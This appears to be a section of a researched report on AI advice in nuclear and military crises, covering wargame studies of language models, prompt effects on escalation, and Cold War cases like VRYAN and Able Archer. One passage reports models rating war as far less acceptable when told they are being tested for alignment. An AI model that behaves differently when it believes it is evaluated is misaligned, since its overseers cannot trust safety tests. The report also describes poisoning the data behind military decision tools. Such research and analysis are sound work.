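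In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defence Secretary Hegseth to ask how much American forces had used AI in the Iran strikes and whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack on the school as a war crime. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

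After CNN's story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate both cases. In a letter reported in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they accused the Pentagon of putting rapid AI adoption ahead of effective governance. They wrote that no shared intelligence report should contain AI-generated errors, especially if it could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country.

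Warner and Reed are the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence and armed services committees, so they may have access to classified information about the incidents. But their letter cites only public reports, so it does not independently confirm either case. The senators also write that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated data in the Minab strike, which goes further than the published evidence about Maven's part.

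Before the war, inspectors had examined how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, had integrated Maven. The DoD Office of Inspector General lists this joint evaluation with a date of 10 February 2026, eighteen days before the strike on the school. The evaluation is classified, so the public cannot tell whether the inspectors warned about old target records. The senators wanted the inspectors general to publish more of their findings this time, and to establish whether other serious failures of AI targeting had stayed secret.

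## Do language models advise escalation?

Language models recommend escalation in some experiments and almost never in others, and how researchers frame the question can matter as much as which model they use. In most of the experiments, a model plays the leader of a country in a crisis, usually against other models, and researchers record its actions instead of asking for its advice. A model that orders a nuclear strike in such a game might still advise a general against one. The games can reveal tendencies that might affect a model's advice, such as a tendency to avoid any concession, but they can't show how often a headquarters would get bad advice.

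### Early experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five language models in wargames. In each game, one model played all eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, in patterns that were hard to predict and that in rare cases included nuclear attacks. According to a summary by the research institute Stanford HAI, the most escalatory model was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people rate highly.

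Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared 107 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. The game had no nuclear options, but the study included human players for comparison, which most later studies do not.

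### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a score without showing it to the models. Complete surrender scored −95, all-out conventional war 100, a nuclear strike on a military target 450, a threat to destroy cities 850 and full-scale nuclear war 1,000.

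At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The only exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. The table counts each model's 14 appearances, including both sides of its game against itself.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least battlefield nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
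| Full-scale nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Full-scale nuclear war happened three times in the simulations, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the top of the escalation scale. The rule gave any nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving up one to three steps.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had been before the crisis, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. Nuclear strikes rarely made an opponent back down. In one of Payne's counts, opponents de-escalated after only four of 28 strikes.

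The 95 per cent figure is easy to misread, because a single strike by either side at any point in a game is enough to count. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two sides 32 choices between them. If each choice had only a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one strike would be

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48,

or nearly half. To reach 95 per cent, the chance would have to be about 9 per cent per choice. That is still alarming, but it is a long way from a model that recommends a nuclear strike almost every time someone asks. The calculation is rough, since it treats every turn as independent.

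### The effect of deadlines

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, and the other nine could run to 40 turns. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Payne suggests that its training in restraint sets a high threshold for using nuclear weapons, which it can cross when defeat is certain.

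Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different stories from the games without them. In one, intelligence reports warned of an imminent nuclear attack, and the instructions stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the enemy was trying to overthrow the government, and the model was told that it must consider all options. A model that used nuclear weapons in these games may have been following instructions as much as reacting to a deadline.

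The better evidence comes from a scenario about a race for mineral deposits, in which the instructions did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 also used them in both of its games in this scenario. But whoever held more territory at turn 15 won everything, so the effect of the deadline is hard to separate from that of the all-or-nothing prize.

The story about an imminent attack also shows how models might handle a doubtful warning. In one game, Gemini accepted the warning and chose full-scale nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude wrote that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. It first pulled its forces back, but later escalated and won. American duty officers were similarly cautious in 1979 and 1980, but they could check the warnings against sensor data, while Claude had only the text of its instructions.

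### Asking for a recommendation

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to asking for advice. In each scenario, they describe a crisis and ask the model to recommend what a named country should do. Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, presents it in *Introducing NDM Bench* (3 December 2026) as a way to examine models before officials use them for real decisions.

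Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In the 76 that concern a crisis or war, the model chooses between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The other scenarios cover arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping other countries from building them. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

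In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models suggested nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools suggesting nuclear threats so readily could help make them seem normal.

The recommendations varied widely by country. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of recommendations to North Korea were for a nuclear threat or strike, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. This isn't necessarily bias, since a recommendation to make a threat may reflect the country's real policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

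The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore receive very different advice, and neither would know unless they compared answers.

These results don't show whether 8 or 22 per cent is too high, because no human experts answered the same questions. The fixed options also ruled out some ordinary diplomacy. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the crisis questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Across all four subjects, the models that chose it usually combined the original options or attached conditions to them.

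### One model, very different answers

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) also used models as advisers, with much more violent results. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The instructions described an academic game, stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and mentioned neither civilians nor ethics.

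Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs even when Alpha was winning comfortably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore come from models that had a reason to treat the deaths as imaginary.

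All three of these recent studies included GPT-5.2, so readers can compare how each study's question affected the same model.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions in a crisis written by experts | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of appearances |
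| Payne, deadline | Lead a country for up to 12 to 20 turns | 100% of appearances |
| Touchent | Advise a country that can launch without risk and wants to win | 93 to 100% of answers |

The percentages measure different things, but the first and last rows are both shares of single answers, so that difference can't explain the gap between them. A few months earlier, in three English-language crisis scenarios in Payne's own *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models had chosen to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions. He called previous warnings about escalation overly simplistic.

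A single sentence in the instructions can change how willing a language model is to start a war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness from 0 to 100, given the war's chance of success, popularity and costs. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the instructions began by telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Ratings fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' ratings without that sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models' ratings when it was included. A model that seems peaceful in an obvious safety test may therefore give a commander more aggressive advice.

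### Is it the models or the games?

The scoring in Payne's games rewarded force. The side that chose the more escalatory action in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Threats to destroy cities carried full weight only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. The models could see territory changing hands, so they had reason to learn that concessions lost games. This makes it less surprising that they never made any, although a leader who cared about the people in those cities might have accepted defeat.

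Payne also acknowledges that twenty-one games is a small sample. GPT-5.2's figure of 17 per cent in open-ended games reflects a single case, and one more would have doubled it. No people played the game, so it is unclear how much of the escalation is peculiar to machines. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the political scientist Emery's hypothesis that highly abstract computer-assisted wargames encourage escalation because they hide the human cost.

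Developers have since replaced the models that Payne tested. Chupilkin's experiment included newer ones, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and their answers still depended on the wording. But the experiment used a single question about starting a war, so it can't show how those models would behave over 20 turns of a nuclear crisis.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models should not be treated as wargames, because wargames exist to study how people decide and a game without people produces data only about models. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict how human leaders would fight. Their objection matters less for decision-support systems, because a commander who consults a model needs to know how that model behaves, even if it behaves unlike a person.

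Panda and Reddie think models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but much less about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, and voice their doubts in private. In remarks to Politico quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*, Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, said "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", but added that researchers don't really know why.

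Training with human feedback is a less likely cause of escalation. Payne's paper argues that this training made GPT-5.2 restrained until defeat was close, which is nearly the opposite of the hypothesis Panda and Reddie attribute to him, that it makes models escalate. Rivera's results also suggest that it restrains models, since the model without such training escalated most.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer another explanation, which is that escalation may depend on the objectives models are given. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, they ran their own game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models set their own goals and could describe any move they liked. They avoided war, though they did carry out nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave one side more battlefield nuclear weapons, the models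 avoided war again. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they don't claim to have settled the question. They propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, varying whether the model has a set goal and whether it chooses from a menu. This experiment would be cheap and well worth doing.

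If they are right, that offers little comfort, because commanders rarely ask for plans without an objective. An officer is more likely to ask how to force the enemy out of a disputed strait than to describe the situation and let the model decide what matters. The explanations are also compatible, because a model's training text might determine which methods it proposes once it has a goal.

### Can simple changes reduce escalation?

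In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's experiment to see whether an ordinary user could make a model less aggressive. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran ten games with each change they tested. The escalation score rises with each violent action and falls slightly with each peaceful one.

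| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Add about 50 words of advice from research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its objectives against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

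The request to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks. Without it, they averaged 0.08 per country per game, or about six in total across ten games with eight countries.

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model departs from its likeliest output. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 70 per cent chance of recommending talks, 25 per cent of recommending a blockade and 5 per cent of recommending a strike. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The chance of a strike becomes

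0.05² / (0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.0045,

or less than half of one per cent. Real models choose word fragments instead of whole options, so the effect is messier, but rare outputs do become rarer.

The same change makes a bad answer more likely if it was already the most likely one. If the model had given the strike a 70 per cent chance, the lower temperature would have raised it to 88 per cent. Consistent advice isn't necessarily safe. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent crisis answers and also recommended nuclear use most often. A low temperature can also hide uncertainty from the user, who would see the same answer every time even if another was nearly as likely. League and Dawson point out that running one model repeatedly measures its bias precisely but can't reveal that it is a bias.

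Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that escalation is not a fixed property of a model, but it gives only weak support for such a broad conclusion. They tested one small model from a peaceful starting point, and even with the best prompt the score on the last day was still 6.5, down from 11.1. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, which matters because restraint can be bad advice too. GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games in Payne's study partly because its opponents learned that they could push it around.

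Instructions can also do harm by accident. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out its reasoning in English, its launch rate in the scenario where Alpha was already winning rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When he told it to reason in Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 per cent. A military that relied on a calming prompt would have to retest it whenever anyone changed the model or the other instructions.

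In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) takes a stricter view than Elbaum and Panter. Matlin argues that a wargame that uses language models should not inform planning or crisis response until it has a safety case that others can audit, and that until then it should be used to look for failures in the models themselves.

### Would anyone follow the advice?

None of these studies gave a model's crisis advice to a person who then had to decide what to do. A small survey experiment put 113 people in a position like Petrov's, with an AI system reporting a likely nuclear attack while other warning data suggested otherwise. But it tested whether people believed a warning, not whether they would accept a plan for responding to it. Jensen and colleagues list experiments with people among the work still to be done.

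Payne doubts that anyone will hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine, but a model could still influence the people who make them. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could amplify leaders' existing blind spots in a crisis. Experiments on other tasks show that people sometimes follow wrong advice from a machine, but a leader might be much warier of a suggestion to use nuclear weapons than of a machine's identification of an aircraft. Leaders might more readily accept a suggestion to issue a threat, which models make far more often. Researchers could test this by giving officers the same crisis scenario with restrained advice, aggressive advice or no advice, and comparing their choices.

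## How could bad advice from a machine lead to war?

The closest historical case of machine advice that might have led to war is VRYAN, a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used around 1980 to compare Soviet and American power. The KGB assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough, so its analysts treated a falling Soviet score as a warning of nuclear war. Historians disagree about how much the model mattered, but the people who built it and fed it data made mistakes that would be easy to repeat with newer tools.

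### A score for Soviet power

The main source on the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released a censored version in 2015.

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The agency had reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without a computer. The model contained 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date, and state planners supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

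The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. The KGB sent the results to the Politburo once a month.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike, a surprise nuclear attack |
| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical. Below this, KGB and military leaders would warn that they could not guarantee the country's security |

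The released text also includes a claim that the Soviet Union would have attacked first within a few weeks of falling below 40. Censors removed the words around the claim, so it is unclear who made it or how good the evidence was. The board found no sign that the model was tied to any military plan, or that the Politburo had ever based plans on its results.

The score may have been roughly right. After studying American simulations that resembled the model, the board concluded that Soviet forces caught by surprise could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war plans required. The weak point was the assumption that the United States would attack once it was strong enough. Better data would not have corrected that assumption, so even an accurate score could have given Soviet leaders a false warning.

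The choice of factors may have made the assumption seem natural, because the Soviet Union's part in the Second World War had begun with a surprise German invasion. Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that a number from a computer appealed to them.

### Looking for signs of an attack

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. He ordered them to look for signs of a nuclear attack. The KGB called both this search and the model VRYAN, or RYaN. The staff had only until November to decide what officers abroad should look for, and some thought the rush produced a poor list.

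The signs eventually included unusually full car parks at government buildings, museums moving their exhibits, mass slaughter of livestock and blood donor campaigns. From February 1983, KGB offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

Few officers in the KGB's London office believed that an attack was coming, and two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, but the office sent reports anyway. In March 1984 it sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. KGB reports from abroad did not normally name their specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not tell that the information came from public news reports.

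The office also reported a local blood donor campaign, because blood drives were on the list. Moscow praised this report as especially interesting. When the London office sent nothing, Moscow sent reminders. The board called the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' fear produced more reports, which increased their fear.

A little arithmetic shows why such reports were nearly worthless one at a time and misleading in bulk. Suppose that a city holds a blood drive in 90 per cent of ordinary fortnights and would certainly hold one in the fortnight before a war. A report of a drive then multiplies the odds of war by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. But if officers find fifty signs of this quality, leave out all the signs that are missing, and an analyst treats the fifty as independent, the odds rise by a factor of

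(1/0.9)⁵⁰ ≈ 194.

Nobody outside the KGB knows how it weighted such reports, but any system that collects only evidence of danger will eventually seem to find danger.

### Was there a war scare in 1983?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. This time the staff tried new communication procedures and moved imaginary forces through several stages of alert. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions to watch the exercise. They also moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them, and stopped other flights for a week, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

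The board found the depth of Soviet leaders' concern "difficult to gauge", but had little doubt that they were genuinely worried. The National Security Archive (2018) published documents from the Soviet side that support this view. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, wrote just after the exercise that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment for attack. A general in the Soviet missile forces recalled that his unit had gone on "combat alert", though it never came close to launching. The archive concedes that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. Kaplan (2021), writing in Slate about newly released State Department documents, goes further, concluding that the United States and the Soviet Union came closer to nuclear war than historians had known.

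Miles makes the main case against a war scare in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using archives from across the former Soviet bloc. He traces most of the story to one KGB defector, Oleg Gordievsky. Soviet officials who would have managed any crisis do not mention Able Archer in their memoirs. Miles also argues that RYaN was only a research project in 1983. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, that the central decisions about RYaN were still to come. The KGB did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986, and many senior officials distrusted computers. The Stasi's head of foreign intelligence thought the project was a "burdensome waste of time".

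Miles and the board seem to contradict each other, since the board describes a model that had been running since 1979. But they may be using the same name for two different things, a model that scored the balance of power and a later system for recognising preparations for an attack. A Stasi (1984) note on talks with KGB experts in August of that year describes the second system as new, which supports Miles's dates.

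The dates also weaken any link between the computer and the exercise. The score of 45 and the best-documented alarmist cables come from 1984, after Able Archer had ended, although some London officers were already worried about exaggerated reports in the summer of 1983. There is good evidence that Soviet forces took precautions, but very little that their leaders considered attacking, and even less that a computer would have been the reason. The American documents that Kaplan relies on can show what American officials believed about Moscow but are a poor guide to what Soviet leaders thought.

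Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts most of Miles's account but doubts that it proves much about how stable the situation was. He asks how much "kindling" for a war there was in 1983 and how strong a "match" Able Archer was. Soviet observers had seen similar exercises every year. Torigian thinks the satellite alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed that September may be the better test, if the Soviets doubted their warning systems because they had already judged a nuclear attack unlikely on political grounds.

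### A mistaken strike that looks deliberate

A war could start with a strike on the wrong target. For example, a targeting tool might label a coastal radar as a missile launcher, and a ship's crew might destroy it. The other government would know only that a missile had hit its radar. If its officers believe that modern weapons hit what their owners aim at, they will try to work out what plan the strike was part of, and may attack before another missile arrives.

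Past mistakes give some reason to doubt this. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Kryuchkov told the head of the Stasi that the Soviet authorities had been "absolutely convinced" it was a spy plane. According to Miles, he later called the incident the most dangerous episode of the decade, but it did not lead to war. The United States and Iran also did not go to war over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down.

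A government that has lost an airliner can wait for an explanation, because its armed forces are as strong as they were the day before. It may feel unable to wait if it has lost the radars it needs to detect a nuclear attack, and it may also be hard to convince that the loss was a mistake. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) presents the findings of an Australian National University project on how AI might affect decisions to go to war. One contributor, the law professor Ashley Deeks, warns that adversaries may be more willing to forgive a human error than a machine's, in which case blaming the software may do little to placate them.

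### Too little time to consult

False advice is more dangerous when the person receiving it has no time to ask anyone else. According to the board, Soviet leaders in the early 1980s would usually have had no more than ten minutes to confer, agree and give orders after confirming an attack. They would probably have been on their way to a bunker at the time. At most three politicians could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and when time was shortest the general secretary could decide alone. Andropov, the general secretary in the autumn of 1983, was gravely ill.

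Fear of delay had already led the Soviet Union to consult fewer people. In August 1981 its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had the other members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, sign a secret agreement that let Moscow order their forces to war without asking them first. The navy also required submarines on duty to be able to launch within 20 minutes, down from four hours.

Some of this fear rested on doubtful information. American Pershing II missiles, which were due to arrive in West Germany at the end of 1983, had a range of about 1,800 kilometres and could not have reached Moscow from there. Warsaw Pact sources gave their range as 2,500 kilometres, which would have meant they could have hit Moscow within a few minutes of launch.

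In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) worries that decision-support tools in nuclear command will further shorten the time for decisions, which he thinks would strengthen biases that already incline leaders towards aggression. One can reasonably reply that the missile's flight time sets the deadline, so a faster tool leaves people more time to decide. If a missile arrives in ten minutes and analysts now need eight of them, software that needs only one would give the leader nine minutes to think instead of two.

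The minutes a fast tool saves are an advantage if the leader spends them talking to people who might disagree. But when Warsaw Pact leaders were short of time, they removed people from the decision. A government with a very fast tool might do the same and then expect an answer in two minutes.

### Several offices with one source

Government offices can mislead a leader by agreeing with each other, much as the Patriot batteries misled each other in 2003. Suppose a president asks the defence ministry, the foreign intelligence service and the presidential staff whether a neighbour is mobilising, and each office asks its own AI tool. All three tools search the same store of reports, where the closest match is a mistranslated railway timetable, and all three answer yes, so the president receives three confirmations that rest on the same faulty document.

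The KGB encouraged a similar kind of agreement. Moscow told its officers in London that it viewed a NATO plan for better crisis communications as a "significant sign" of preparations for a surprise attack. It also praised the Czechoslovak service's reports on an American civil-defence agency as "priceless". Officers abroad therefore knew what Moscow believed before they reported to it. In the 2026 case of the Chinese ship, the standard format of an intelligence report hid the fact that a chatbot had supplied its main conclusion.

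Intelligence agencies know about this danger, and rival agencies are often glad to contradict each other. The London officers also show that people inside a system can see its faults. But dissent helps only if it reaches the person who decides, and the officers' doubts hardly mattered because they told their chief and then sent Moscow the evidence it wanted.

Agreement can also be falsely reassuring. In May 1984, American intelligence agencies told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. In June, the government's intelligence officer for warning wrote a memo summarising evidence to the contrary, and the head of the CIA sent it to the president. The agencies' August assessment still repeated the May conclusion in almost the same words. A language model searching those files would have found the confident view in the most authoritative documents.

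### Deceiving the tool

An enemy could also cause the bad advice on purpose. In Erskine's report, Deeks warns that another state might "poison" a system's data, which means planting false examples or records so that the system gives wrong answers. For instance, someone might alter the records a tool uses to learn what a normal week at a naval base looks like. The tool would then flag an ordinary week as preparation for war, an analyst would pass on the alert, and a leader might send the fleet to sea.

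A country seems to have little reason to make a nuclear-armed rival believe it is under attack. Most deception in war aims to hide something or to make the enemy feel safe. A third country or an armed group might want to start a war between two other countries, but it would need access to data that both guard closely.

The greater danger may be deception that has an unintended effect. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the Washington research centre CSIS ran with experienced officials in 2023. Some players wanted to slow events down and gain an advantage by confusing the AI tools that helped the rival's leaders analyse the crisis. Others worried that attacking the rival's communications would make bad algorithms worse, because the tools would keep giving advice based on old information. A tool that normally detects a certain amount of radio traffic might also flag a sudden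 silence as a sign of attack, even if the attacker only wanted to hide a small operation.

### Choosing from a narrow menu

A tool can mislead a leader by leaving out options, even if all its facts are correct. Suppose a staff asks a language model how to force a blockading fleet out of a strait. The model returns three plans: sink one ship, attack the port or mine the approaches. The staff compare the three, and the leader picks the first because it is the mildest. Nobody considers offering the other side a way to withdraw, because the model didn't list it.

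Rautenbach considers this kind of influence more important than the "killer robots" that dominate public debate. He expects people to keep the final say over nuclear weapons in most cases, but the tools will affect how they see the problem and what choices they think they have. There is some evidence for this concern, since language models often suggest making threats in simulated crises.

Leaders can always ask for another option, but the CSIS games don't show whether they would notice if somebody had left out the diplomatic ones. When the crisis began, every player combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures, and none relied on military force alone. But they picked from a menu of 24 options that CSIS had divided equally among diplomacy, information, military action and economics, so the result shows only that experienced people use a balanced menu when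 they have one.

### When alerts set off alerts

Two countries' warning tools could each prompt military moves that trigger warnings from the other. One country's tool detects an exercise across the border and recommends a higher state of readiness. Its commanders disperse aircraft and send out more surveillance flights. The other country's tool detects those movements and recommends the same. After a few rounds, both sides really are preparing for war, and each side's tool is correctly reporting the other's preparations.

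This could have happened during Able Archer. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for American air forces in Europe, saw that Soviet forces were on a higher alert but advised against raising the American alert in response. The board thought he and the other officers had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance". If a tool had recommended matching every Soviet step, an officer who followed it would have produced the signs the KGB was looking for.

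Players in the CSIS games saw the same danger. They wanted more surveillance of the rival but feared that its automated warning systems would wrongly flag this as preparation to attack. CSIS counters that wars are rare and surveillance flights are common, so a tool trained on past data should usually predict that more flights will not lead to war.

Whether a tool treats war as rare depends on how people build it. It will not if its developers train it on equal numbers of peaceful and warlike examples, or write a rule that any dispersal of aircraft triggers an alert. The KGB chose the factors for its model from the history of a world war. A tool that always predicted peace would be useless for warning, so its users would have a reason to make it more sensitive.

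### A month of false warnings

Repeated alarms matter even if each one is unlikely. Imagine two nuclear powers in a crisis that lasts 30 days. On any given day, each has a 1 per cent chance of a false warning serious enough to reach senior leaders. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such warning during the month is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45.

The exponent is 60 because two countries each face the risk on 30 days. On alert, there are more movements to misread and people set their tools to be more sensitive. If this doubles the daily chance to 2 per cent, the probability for the month becomes

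1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70.

The higher figure assumes that both sides are on alert from the first day. If they go on alert only after a false warning, the chance of that warning is still 45 per cent, but the chance of a second rises from about 12 to 20 per cent. A second warning may be more dangerous because it can seem to confirm the first.

In the eighteen months to June 1980, the American warning system produced two false displays that led to a threat assessment conference, or about one every nine months. As an illustration, if both countries had false warnings at that rate, the chance of at least one in any 30-day period would be about 20 per cent.

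A false warning leads to war only if several more steps follow. Duty officers must fail to catch the error, leaders must believe the warning and decide that waiting is more dangerous than acting, and their forces must carry out the order. Unless the first strike is nuclear, the other side must also respond with force, and both governments must fail to stop the fighting. The table combines these steps into two, again with invented figures.

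| Situation | Daily chance of a serious false warning, per side | Leaders believe it and attack | The other side's response leads to war | Chance of war in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal readiness | 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.6% |
| Both sides on alert | 2% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1.2% |
| On alert, and each side expects the worst | 2% | 2 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 4.7% |

Doubling the number of false warnings doubles the risk of war. Doubling the chance of a bad human decision at each of the two later steps then roughly quadruples that risk. Political hostility could therefore matter more than software quality, because it affects several steps at once.

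We can't work out the true figures from history. Leaders did not launch after any of five serious false alarms between 1979 and 1995, but five cases are too few to prove that the risk is small. Even if each alarm had carried a 45 per cent chance of a launch, the chance of no launch after any of the five would have been about 5 per cent (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The details are more reassuring than the count, because in the American cases people stopped several steps short of a launch.

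### Could better information prevent a war?

Many wars begin partly because one side misjudges the other's strength or intentions, so tools that reduce uncertainty might make war less likely. CSIS makes this argument and criticises earlier warnings about AI and escalation for relying on imagined scenarios instead of experiments.

The CSIS games involved 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They made decisions for a nuclear power whose small ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One group knew how capable the rival's AI was, while the other knew only that the rival had AI. The rival's moves followed a script, from a standoff to limited missile strikes and then to large conventional attacks that hit early-warning radars and satellites.

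The groups did not differ significantly in how forcefully they responded to the standoff or in how they judged the risk of nuclear war. After the large attacks, however, the players who did not know what the rival's AI could do chose significantly stronger conventional strikes, hoping to persuade the rival to stop. No player used nuclear weapons.

The games are better evidence about fear of a rival's AI than about AI advice. No player consulted an AI tool, and no group played in a world without AI for comparison. Each group had about fifteen people, so CSIS could also have missed a fairly large effect. It acknowledges that it needs more players, including more from outside the United States. The one clear difference suggests that secrecy about military AI could be dangerous in itself. Luba Zatsepina, a contributor to Erskine's report, reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear command. She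 expects competition in AI to make each side's decisions harder to predict.

Two other contributors, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, are more hopeful. They want leaders to have what they call "security dilemma sensibility", the ability to see that an opponent may be acting out of fear and that one's own actions may have caused that fear. They think AI could help by finding patterns in past and current events that analysts miss. They use the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer as thought experiments.

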